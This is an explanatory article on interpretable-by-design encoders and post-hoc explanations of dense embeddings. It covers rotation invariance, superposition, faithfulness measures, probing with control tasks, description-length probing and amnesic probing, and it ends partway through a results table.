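# Interpretable-by-design encoders and post-hoc explanation of dense embeddings: what each can and cannot show

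## Why a dense embedding cannot be read directly, and two responses

An encoder is a neural network, or part of one, that turns an input such as a text or an image into a fixed-length list of numbers called an embedding. Search engines, recommendation systems and classifiers use embeddings because computers can compare them quickly and a well-trained encoder gives related inputs similar embeddings. Most current embeddings are dense, meaning nearly all of their numbers are nonzero. An embedding has hundreds or thousands of numbers, and nobody assigned a meaning to any of them in training, so a person who reads them learns nothing about the input.

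The difficulty of reading a dense embedding matters when someone has to justify what a system did. If a search engine returns a document, the user may want to know whether it matched the query in meaning, shared only its topic, or merely repeated its words. The similarity score mixes all three, as Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*. Some researchers respond by explaining the finished encoder with separate tools, while others constrain the encoder during training so that its parts have stated meanings.

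### How an encoder makes and compares embeddings

Google's Gemini Embedding 2 is a typical recent encoder. Choi and Duerig (2026) announced it in March 2026, in *Gemini Embedding 2*, as a model that maps text, images, video, audio and documents into a single space, so that people can search for a video with a written query. The technical report of the same name, by Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues (2026), describes how it works. The software splits the input into tokens, which are small units such as pieces of words. A transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, computes one vector for each token, taking into account the tokens around it. The encoder then averages these vectors and multiplies the average by a matrix to produce 3,072 numbers.

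Each training example pairs a query with a target that belongs with it. Training minimizes a loss that falls when the query's embedding moves closer to its own target and further from the other targets in the batch. Closeness here means cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. The dot product is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. Cosine similarity equals the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

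The vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a dot product of 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. Both have length 1, so their cosine similarity is also 0.6.

A search system encodes its documents in advance, encodes each query as it arrives, and returns the documents with the highest similarity to the query. A classifier can work in the same way, by encoding the names of the classes and choosing the nearest. Alternatively, an engineer fits a linear classifier, which holds one list of weights per class and scores an input by the dot product of those weights with the embedding. In all of these uses the embedding affects the result only through dot products. (Cosine similarity is no exception, since a vector's squared length is its dot product with itself.)

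### Rotation: why a single coordinate need have no meaning

Rotating both example vectors by 45 degrees changes the first to (0.71, 0.71) and the second to (−0.14, 0.99). Every coordinate is different, but the dot product is −0.10 + 0.70, which is still 0.6.

The same holds in any number of dimensions. A rotation matrix R satisfies RᵀR = I, where I is the identity matrix, so (Ru)·(Rv) = uᵀRᵀRv = u·v. If an engineer applies the same rotation to every embedding in a search index and to the queries, each search returns the same documents in the same order. A linear classifier also gives the same scores if its weights are rotated too. Suppose an analyst decides that the second coordinate in the example measures how formal a text is. The first text scores 0 for formality before the rotation and 0.71 after it, but the system behaves identically, so its behaviour gives no reason to prefer one reading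 over the other.

Training often does not fix the orientation of an embedding space. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied simple linear models that learn vectors for users and the items they consume. If one set of vectors solves the training problem, so does every rotated copy of it. *Word Embeddings* (2020) reports that in practice, training the same method twice on the same texts gives two spaces with random orientations, so a word's vectors from the two runs cannot be meaningfully compared until the spaces are aligned.

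In some layers inside a network, the architecture makes the coordinate axes special. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, say these layers have a "privileged basis". The usual cause is a function that acts on each coordinate separately, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Rotating the vectors before such a function changes the result, so training somewhat favors features that line up with the axes, but doesn't guarantee that they will. Word embeddings have no such function, and neither does the final matrix multiplication in Gemini Embedding 2.

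The argument concerns the axes, and other directions can still have meaning. Elhage and colleagues give the standard example of subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman" to get a gender direction, which usually does not line up with any axis. One can also look for a rotation that makes the axes readable. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) describes work by Park and colleagues, who rotated word embeddings until each row or column had only a few large values. They then asked people to spot an intruder placed among words that scored highly on one axis, which is easy only if the other words have something in common.

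Training can also break the symmetry by treating some coordinates differently from others. Gemini Embedding 2 does this because Google wanted customers to be able to shorten its embeddings to save storage. Its training adds separate losses for the first 768 numbers alone and the first 1,536 alone, a technique called Matryoshka representation learning. A rotation that mixes the first 768 numbers with the rest would change those losses. But *Objective-Specific Privileged Bases via Full-Prefix Matryoshka Learning* (Talukder, Chlenski and Pe'er, 2026) shows that training on only a few such lengths separates blocks of coordinates from one another and still allows any rotation within a block. The order of the blocks carries information, though it doesn't give any individual coordinate a meaning. In *Peeling the Matryoshka* (2026), a measure computed from shortened embeddings, without further training,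 correctly identified the more general of two concepts in 69.1% of parent–child pairs and in 91.3% of pairs two or more levels apart in a hierarchy.

Deleting coordinates roughly shows how information is spread among them. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) cites a result by Takeshita and colleagues, who removed up to half of the coordinates at random and found only minor losses in retrieval and classification. If each important property had its own coordinate, deleting half of the coordinates at random should have removed about half of those properties.

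Even the similarity score, the one number people do read, needs some care, because it changes when the embedding space is stretched, though not when it is rotated. Steck and colleagues showed that, under one common training objective, one can rescale each dimension by an arbitrary factor without changing any of the model's predictions, while the cosine similarities between items change a great deal. In an extreme case, each item was similar only to itself. Their proof covers linear models trained on dot products, and one of their remedies is to train on cosine similarity directly, as Google did. Geometry also matters in large text encoders. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) compares nineteen of them. Removing the ten leading directions improved cosine's results for all nine encoders whose embeddings are concentrated in a few directions, and slightly worsened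 them on average for the other ten.

### Superposition: more features than dimensions

Rotation is not the only obstacle. Under the superposition hypothesis, the model stores more features than it has dimensions, so no rotation can put each feature on its own axis. An encoder with 3,072 dimensions, for example, has room for only 3,072 perpendicular directions. If each direction held one feature, the right rotation would align them all with the axes, but the hypothesis implies that there are more features than directions.

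In this literature, a feature is roughly a property of the input that the network represents, such as "is written in French". Elhage and colleagues tried three definitions and were not confident in any of them. When features outnumber dimensions, some of the directions that represent them must overlap, meaning their dot product is not zero. Reading one feature then also picks up a little of the features that overlap with it, which is called interference.

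*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which three features are stored as directions of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has dot product −0.5. If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the stored vector is the first direction itself, and its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting the negative values to zero recovers the three strengths exactly, even though the vector has only two numbers. But if all three features are present with equal strength, the directions cancel and the stored vector is (0, 0), the same as if none were present. The scheme therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that each feature is usually absent and features rarely occur together.

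Elhage and colleagues found that small networks learn such arrangements. They trained networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When the features were nearly always present, the network gave perpendicular directions to the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. The number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so larger spaces have room for far more features.

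It is less certain whether large models do the same. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) traces the modern form of the idea to early work on embeddings by Arora and colleagues and by Goh. Researchers often cite neurons that respond to several unrelated things as evidence of superposition, but Shi and colleagues note that a plain rotation also produces such neurons. Rotating two perpendicular features by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both, although the features do not overlap and the rotation can be reversed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, listing an embedding's features requires looking for more directions than the embedding has numbers, as sparse autoencoders do.

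### Explaining the finished model, or constraining it in training

Post-hoc explanation analyzes a trained encoder without changing it. The analyst might train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from the embeddings, or compute how much each input word contributed to a score. The by-design approach changes the encoder so that specified parts of its computation serve as the explanation.

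The by-design approach is older than the post-hoc one. Its classical examples are linear regression and decision trees. In 1986 Hastie and Tibshirani proposed generalized additive models, which apply a separate curve to each input variable and add up the results. According to *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026), such models could not handle complex language tasks. Deep networks could, and post-hoc methods spread with them. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) adds a commercial reason, which is that companies usually pick a general-purpose model off the shelf and think about explaining it later. Lipton distinguished transparency from post-hoc explanation in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), but warned that the division "is not absolute". Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes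 decisions call for interpretable models. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh and colleagues trained networks to predict through a layer of named concepts.

Gao and colleagues distinguish the two approaches by whether a method's readable components are part of the computation, so that changing them directly changes the output. They call methods that meet this test intrinsic, meaning interpretable by design. A concept layer qualifies because the final prediction depends on its values, but a probe does not, since altering its prediction has no effect on the encoder.

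### Borderline cases

Some methods add a readable layer to an encoder that was not trained to be readable. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) freeze a trained image encoder. For each concept, such as "stripes", they collect embeddings of images with and without it and fit a linear boundary between the two groups. The direction perpendicular to that boundary represents the concept, and an image's concept score is the scaled dot product of its embedding with that direction. A sparse linear classifier, one with few non-zero weights, then predicts the label from the scores alone.

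The loss in accuracy varied by dataset. On a skin-lesion dataset, a model using eight concepts scored 0.947, against the original model's 0.963, on a scale where 1 is perfect. On CIFAR100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, accuracy fell from 0.701 to 0.520. Adding an optional second path from the full embedding to the label raised it to 0.680, but the label then no longer depends only on the concepts. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) is a variant that extracts the concepts from the encoder's own embeddings and uses a multimodal language model to describe them.

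The new classifier is interpretable by design under Gao and colleagues' test, because changing a concept score changes the prediction. That label does not apply to the encoder below it, which is as opaque as before. The claim that a given direction in the encoder's embedding space stands for stripes is post-hoc.

Other methods compute an explanation from outside the model, but only after the model has been trained to support it. A common way to measure a word's importance is to delete it and see how the output changes. However, an ordinary model may never have been trained on inputs with deleted words, so its output may change because of the gap itself rather than the loss of that particular word. Madsen and colleagues describe models trained on partly masked inputs to avoid this. Guide Labs took a similar approach with its language model Steerling-8B, presented in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable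 Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026). Training gives the model a representation of "no information at this position", which attribution uses as its point of comparison. For encoders, Opitz and colleagues describe a method that divides a similarity score among pairs of words, one from each text. It works approximately on any off-the-shelf encoder, but the encoder must first be fine-tuned if the contributions are to add up exactly to the score.

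In these cases the model does not compute its output through the explanation, so the methods are not intrinsic. They are not strictly post-hoc either, because the model was trained to support the explanation. It seems best to reserve "post-hoc" for methods that the model's training did nothing to support, and to treat these as a mixture of the two.

"Interpretable by design" and "post-hoc" describe how someone obtained an explanation, not whether it is true. Madsen and colleagues give the example of neural module networks, which answer a question by chaining sub-networks with names such as "filter" and "find-max-num". The chain is readable by design, but each sub-network is opaque and may not do what its name suggests. By contrast, Elhage and colleagues did not constrain their toy networks to be readable, but because they had made up the features themselves, they could inspect the weights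 after training and see exactly which direction stood for which feature.

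## What makes an explanation faithful

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how a model reached its output, and plausible if it convinces people. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argued that many papers confuse the two. For example, if a text generator is trained to imitate human-written explanations and then attached to a classifier, its explanations will sound right because training rewarded that, but training didn't require them to match the classifier's computation. In Jacovi and Goldberg's worst case, a judge reads such an explanation next to a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and believes it gives the model's actual reasons.

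An explanation can also fail in the opposite way, by carrying the right information in a form that means nothing to a person. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that when one network describes a model's internal activations in words and another rebuilds the activations from the description, the two could learn a private code in which ordinary words stand for directions in the activation space.

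Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people's opinions of an explanation cannot measure its faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether it matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model. They also reject measuring faithfulness by whether explanations help users make better decisions. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model, even though the highlights don't show how it works. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, because every explanation simplifies, and they ask researchers to measure how faithful a method is for a given model, task or input.

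Measurements also show that a method can do better than another on one of these properties and worse on the other. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) assembled seven text datasets in which people had marked the passages that support the correct answer. It compared attention weights, which a network uses when averaging its word vectors, with LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of a text. On movie reviews, attention agreed better with the human markings, scoring 0.417 against 0.280 for LIME and 0.259 for random scores. But removing the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the classifier's confidence by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.129 for attention. LIME did better than attention on this removal test on all seven datasets, but agreed better with people on only two.

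### Infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness

The removal test is one of three widely used measures of faithfulness. Let s(x) be the model's score for the output in question, such as the probability of the class it predicts for the text x. A rationale R is a set of words offered as the explanation. Write x[R] for the text with only those words kept, and x[−R] for the text with those words deleted. DeYoung and colleagues define:

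sufficiency = s(x) − s(x[R])

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x[−R])

A good rationale has a low sufficiency value, which means that the rationale alone nearly preserves the model's score, and a high comprehensiveness value, which means that the score falls when the rationale is removed.

Infidelity applies to attributions, which give every feature a number instead of selecting a few. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define it for an attribution φ as:

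infidelity = E[(φ·I − (s(x) − s(x − I)))²]

Here I is a random change subtracted from the input, and E is the average over such changes. The dot product φ·I is the drop in score that the attribution predicts, and s(x) − s(x − I) is the actual drop. Infidelity is the average squared difference between them, so lower is better.

A rationale can do well on sufficiency and badly on comprehensiveness. Suppose a classifier gives a review a score of 0.9 if it contains "excellent" or "superb", and 0.5 otherwise. For the review "an excellent, superb film", suppose the rationale is "excellent". Keeping only that word leaves the score at 0.9, so sufficiency is 0, the best possible value here. Deleting it also leaves the score at 0.9, because "superb" remains, so comprehensiveness is 0, the worst possible value here. The rationale "excellent, superb" does well on both measures, with a sufficiency of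 0 and a comprehensiveness of 0.4.

The attribution with the lowest infidelity depends on which deletions are tested. If each deletion removes a single word, the score never changes, and the best attribution gives both words zero. If each deletion removes both words, the score falls by 0.4, and any attribution whose two values add up to 0.4 is perfect, including one that gives all the credit to "excellent". If all three deletions (either word alone, or both) are equally likely, the best attribution gives each word about 0.13 and is off by about 0.13 every time, because a sum of separate contributions cannot represent the fact that either word is enough.

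Yeh and colleagues proved a general version of this. If one makes tiny changes to one feature at a time, the gradient is the best attribution. If one deletes one feature at a time, the best attribution is occlusion, which scores a feature by the effect of its removal. A certain weighting of larger deletions yields Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over every order in which the features could be added. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the underlying tension between accuracy at the input itself and accuracy averaged over the neighborhood that the changes define.

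Some researchers require a rationale to pass tests of both sufficiency and necessity. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025), which studies networks that classify graphs, takes the harmonic mean of the two scores, so a zero on either gives zero overall. It proves that for some tasks the smallest explanation that identifies the class scores zero, much as "excellent" does here. A network designed to output minimal explanations can therefore produce explanations that are unfaithful by this standard.

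Explanation length also complicates comparisons, since deleting long phrases removes more text than deleting single words. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) deals with this by deleting the same number of distinct tokens for every method. Stability, meaning that similar inputs get similar explanations, cannot replace any of these measures because, as Yeh and colleagues note, the most stable explanation is one that never changes.

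### Why the measures disagree

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, proved that any two of the three measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Their proof uses a model with four features that scores 20 when all are present. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The table compares three attributions, taking the two highest-ranked features of each attribution as its rationale.

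| Attribution | Rationale | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | features 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | features 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | features 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution does best on one measure. The first exactly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, but its top two features alone give a score of only 1 out of 20.

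Shanklin and colleagues trace the disagreement to three choices they identify in eight published measures: what the explanation asserts about the model, which altered inputs to compare with the original, and how to combine the results. They argue that the measures would differ even if computed perfectly, so they are not noisy readings of one quantity. In their view, "faithful" has no definite meaning until someone makes these choices. For example, the rationale "excellent" is correct as a claim that this word is enough for the score, but wrong as a claim that the score depends on it.

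One way to settle what an explanation asserts is to look at how people use it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's output on related inputs. This test differs from the user tests that Jacovi and Goldberg reject because the observer predicts what the model will do, whether or not the model is right. An observer who knew only that "excellent" was the reason would probably predict, incorrectly, that the score would fall without it.

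Shanklin and colleagues apply their analysis to credit refusals. A US lender that turns down an applicant must send a notice stating the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons with Shapley values, which divide the score difference between the applicant and an approved reference profile among factors such as credit history. The notice lists the factors with the largest contributions. The score is the log-odds of default, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability that the applicant will not repay.

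The reference profile is easier to choose. Shanklin and colleagues favor one close to the approval threshold, because the notice has to explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them. One of the regulator's examples compares applicants with those at or slightly above the passing score. Wells Fargo's procedure allows such a reference, though its illustration used a favorable profile at the 75th percentile of each predictor.

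Factors that act together are harder to explain. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to the log-odds only when they occur together, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values give each of the first two factors 2, so a notice that lists the two largest contributions names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either factor in the pair would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either reason on the notice. If the lender had the wrong figure for credit use, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

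Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone does not solve the problem. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one changes nothing, so neither gets any credit, as in the "excellent" and "superb" example. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of the notice is a reason not to split joint effects, but does not determine what rule to use instead.

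### Correct about the computation, misleading about its meaning

The measures described so far use only the model's inputs and score. A designer can also build the explanation into the computation. In a select-then-predict model, one component picks out words from a text and a second predicts from those words alone. DeYoung and colleagues regarded such models as inherently faithful and did not run their faithfulness measures on them.

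In a select-then-predict model, one component picks words from the text and a second predicts the label from those words alone. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes how the first component could make the decision itself and signal it through the positions of the words it picks, for example by choosing words near the start for one class and near the end for another. To test whether positions carried such information, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier to guess a model's decision from the selected positions, without the words. For one select-then-predict model, it guessed correctly 62.8% of the time on a two-class sentiment dataset, where chance is 50%, and 42.4% on a four-class news dataset, where chance is 25%. The design allows the second component to use this signal, but these results do not prove that it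 did.

The first component might also base its decision on one phrase and pass on a different phrase that reliably leads to the same answer. In either case, a reader would be right that the second component saw only the highlighted words, but wrong about why the first component chose them. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore require an explanation to give a correct account of the causal steps, and require that account to match what people take the explanation to mean.

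### Five conditions, and whether they favor designed models

In 2026, Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs similarly distinguished causal faithfulness, which concerns a variable's role in the computation, from semantic faithfulness, which concerns its description. They call a model inherently interpretable if its training procedure produces models that meet five conditions.

| Condition | Requirement | Type |
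|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The variables in the explanation take part in computing the output. | Causal |
| Agreement | The explanation predicts the effect of an intervention on the output, within a stated tolerance. | Causal |
| Validity | The model's training supported the kind of intervention in question. | Causal |
| Interpretation | Each variable's description accurately describes what the variable encodes. | Semantic |
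| Coverage | The variables account for at least a stated share of the output, and the explanation reports the remainder. | Semantic |

Like infidelity, agreement compares a predicted change with an observed one, but it limits the error of each intervention instead of averaging the errors. It requires |Δℓ − Δℓ̂| ≤ ξ for each intervention, where ℓ is the logit (the model's raw score for an output), Δℓ is the observed change, Δℓ̂ is the predicted change and ξ is the tolerance.

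A variable can meet the causal conditions but not the semantic ones. Suppose a variable labeled "sports" also carries information about gender. The explanation may predict exactly what happens when someone changes the variable, even though the label describes only part of its content.

Guide Labs wrote these conditions as the specification for its own model, Steerling-8B, so it matters whether other methods could meet them. The nativeness condition, much like Gao and colleagues' test for intrinsic methods, rules out probes but allows word attribution, because the input words are part of any text model's computation. A model designed to be interpretable can still fail the agreement, interpretation or coverage conditions, so one has to measure all three.

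Guide Labs' definition of validity, by contrast, requires that the model "has been trained on, or explicitly regularized for" the altered states. If an analyst deletes words from the input of an ordinary model, the resulting attribution fails this requirement even if it predicts every effect exactly, because the model wasn't trained for such deletions. Models designed to be interpretable therefore do better on validity partly because of how it is defined.

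There is good reason for some condition of this kind. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common ways of editing a network's internal activations often push them into states that the network does not normally produce. In cases the paper calls pernicious, the edit activates hidden pathways, so the response may be poor evidence of normal behavior. The paper also describes harmless cases, in which the edit moves the activations only in directions that do not affect behavior. The altered state and its effect are therefore what matter, and the training history is only indirect evidence about them.

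Researchers can also test directly whether masked inputs are unfamiliar to a model. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) made masking familiar by fine-tuning models on texts with anywhere from none to all of the words masked, leaving half of each batch untouched to preserve normal performance. They then used a statistical test to compare the model's internal embeddings of each masked test input with those from a validation set. The test can detect unfamiliar inputs, but passing it does not prove that an input is familiar. When they scored nine attribution methods on 16 datasets using the fine-tuned models, methods based on masking were generally more faithful than those based on gradients.

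The fine-tuning only made masking a fair test, so even an opaque model can satisfy validity after modest extra training. For internal variables, Guide Labs itself accepts edits that stay within the range of values observed in the model. An analyst could make such edits to a sparse autoencoder's feature in an ordinary model, without specially training the model. But staying within the range is a weak safeguard, because two variables can each have a normal value in a combination that never occurs.

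A fairer version of validity would require evidence, from any source, that the model handles the altered state normally. Training on masked inputs would still be an advantage, but other methods could meet this standard. The Guide Labs team also state that probes and sparse autoencoders violate agreement. Their reasons show only that agreement isn't guaranteed, and an analyst can check it for a particular feature by editing that feature and measuring the effect. This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's proposal to hold "inherently interpretable" models to the same tests as post-hoc methods. They cite attention weights, which some researchers considered inherently interpretable until later work cast doubt on their faithfulness.

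### From the model to the world

Scientists often want to use an explanation to learn about the thing the model predicts, such as a disease. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that a faithful explanation of an accurate model is not enough on its own for this. Accuracy means that the model's outputs match what happens, and faithfulness means that the explanation matches the model, but neither shows that the model works the way the world does.

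Their first case comes from DeGrave and colleagues, who studied networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Explanations showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that label the left and right sides of the image. These explanations were faithful, since swapping a marker between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size. The markers were predictive only because the positive and negative images came from different sources. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals. The explanations had presented the markers in the same way as signs of disease in the lungs, and telling them apart required outside knowledge.

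Testing at more hospitals exposed that problem but would not expose every problem like it. Suppose sick patients lie differently from healthy ones in every population available for testing. A model that detects posture and a model that detects disease would then make identical predictions on all of the data, so no accuracy check could tell them apart. Researchers would have to break the link deliberately, for instance by finding a ward where staff position every patient the same way. To do that, they must already know something about how posture and disease are related.

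The gap remains even if the model is right about every possible input, because it can produce the same outputs as a natural process by different steps. Oh and Jin accept that explanations can suggest hypotheses, provided that theory, independent evidence or experiments give reason to take them seriously.

One way to make a faithful explanation of a model also describe the world is to build the right structure into the model. Oh and Jin grant that this can work, but point out that the designer has then assumed the structure rather than discovered it. The constraint also covers only what the designer specifies. For example, a designer might force a model to identify disease before making a diagnosis, which would stop it from using posture instead, but the model could still carry out each step in a way that doesn't resemble anything in the body.

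## Probes: information that is present and information that is used

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether an encoder's embeddings carry the topic of a text. The analyst collects texts with known topics, runs them through the encoder without changing its weights, and trains a probe to predict the topic from the embedding alone. A linear probe is a linear classifier that adds a constant to each class's score and converts the scores into probabilities:

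p(y | h) = softmax(Ah + b)

Here h is the embedding, A holds one row of weights per class, b holds the constants, and the softmax function makes the scores positive and scales them to add up to 1. Training adjusts only A and b. The analyst then measures the probe's accuracy on new texts and compares it with the accuracy of always guessing the most common class.

High accuracy shows that a classifier of this type can recover the property from these embeddings, on data like the test data, but not that the model uses the property. Suppose an encoder outputs two numbers, s for sentiment (1 for positive, −1 for negative) and t for topic (1 for films, −1 for restaurants). An output layer with weights (2, 0) computes the score 2s + 0t and predicts "positive" if the score is above zero. A probe that checks the sign of t gets the topic right every time, but setting t to 0 for every text doesn't change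 any of the model's scores or predictions.

Whether a property is used depends on which system takes the embedding as input. The sentiment classifier does not use the topic, but a search engine that compares the same embeddings by dot product does. For example, a positive film review (1, 1) and a positive restaurant review (1, −1) have a similarity of 1 − 1 = 0. Erasing the topic, the second coordinate, raises their similarity to 1.

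### Control tasks and random encoders

A probe learns from labeled examples, so its accuracy partly reflects what it has memorized. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They probed ELMo, a text encoder, for each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, and trained a second probe to predict those tags. The random tags follow no grammatical rule, so the second probe has to identify each word and memorize its tag. They called the random-tag task a control task, and defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

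A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The larger probe was therefore much better at memorizing, which may explain its extra 0.1 points on the real task. Shrinking the hidden layer raised selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining probes at the time, did not reliably raise selectivity.

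Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that accuracy may be higher on the first layer simply because it makes the word easier to identify, and the word is a strong clue to its part of speech.

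Random encoders provide another baseline. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word embeddings but replaced its contextual layers with an untrained network. A linear probe still scored 96.3%. Random layers can preserve much of the information in their input, so a score of 97% on the trained layers is weak evidence of what those layers learned. The same caution applies to the features of sparse autoencoders and to concept bottlenecks.

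Control tasks rest on the assumption that the embedding holds no information about the random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questioned this after its own type of probe scored 74.48% on a control task, although other tests suggested the probe learned little by itself. Each random tag depends only on the word, and embeddings usually identify the word, so some of the control accuracy comes from the embedding.

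A control is most useful when it targets a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying an internal state from a language model's written reasoning into another run would succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The control shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes scored higher than the control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

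### Encoding properties the task does not need

Control tasks help establish that a property is present. People have often gone further and argued that if a trained model's embeddings contain a property, the model must need it for its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* using natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. They built a training set in which the main verb of every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help a model choose among the three answers. They trained some models on this set and others on the same number of ordinary examples, then probed both groups for tense.

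The probe detected tense with nearly identical accuracy after past-tense training and ordinary training. For a recurrent network that averages its word vectors, the accuracies were 82.8% and 82.9%, where chance is 50%. Ravichander and colleagues found similar results when they probed for whether the subject or object of a sentence was singular or plural.

Most of this information came from the models' pretrained word embeddings. When the same network started from random embeddings instead, the probe's accuracy fell to 63.1% after past-tense training and 63.8% after ordinary training. Both figures are above chance, and the probe could still detect tense about as well in the models that had no use for it as in the others.

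In an artificial version of the task, the model had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, "a" or "b". The experimenters inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. It had no bearing on the answer, but a probe could detect it in the embeddings well above chance. Smaller encoders retained less of this information. The networks were small by current standards, so we can't conclude from these experiments how often modern encoders keep properties they don't need. The experiments do show that we can't infer from a probe's accuracy whether a model needs a property for its task.

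### Description length: how easily a probe learns

A probe's accuracy also does not measure the effort needed to achieve it. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring how many bits it would take to send all the labels to someone who already has the embeddings. If a probe gives the correct label a probability of p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit when p is 1/2 and 3 bits when p is 1/8.

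The recipient needs the probe too, so its complexity has to count toward the cost. In the version called online coding, the sender transmits a small block of labels without using a probe. Both sides train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next one. They then retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until they have covered the dataset. With K classes and t₁ labels in the first block, the total length is:

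L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | their embeddings)

Here θᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. If a probe can learn the property from a few examples, it soon predicts well and the code is short.

On ELMo's word-embedding layer, a probe scored higher on random control tags than on real parts of speech, at 96.3% against 93.7%, but the random tags needed a longer code, at 302 kilobits against 173. Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten probe designs. Accuracy was higher on the random tags for eight of them, while the code was shorter for the real tags for all ten. Code length also separated trained from random encoders more clearly. In another experiment on parts of speech, accuracy was 97.8% for the trained encoder and 95.7% for the random one, while the codes took 192 and 294 kilobits.

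*Pareto Probing* (2020) similarly argues that probing should weigh a probe's accuracy against its complexity. Both methods better measure how accessible a property is, but neither tests whether the model uses it. In the two-number example, the topic would have a very short code even though the output layer ignores it.

### Amnesic probing: removing a property

One can test whether a model uses a property by removing it from the embeddings and seeing whether the model's behavior changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this in *Amnesic Probing* with BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the directions it relied on from the embeddings, and repeated this with new probes until they did no better than guessing the most common class. The rest of the model then predicted words from the altered embeddings. As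 a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. The table shows results for three of the six properties, in percent. Before any deletion, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common class | Word prediction after removing the property | Word prediction after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
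| Named entity type | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
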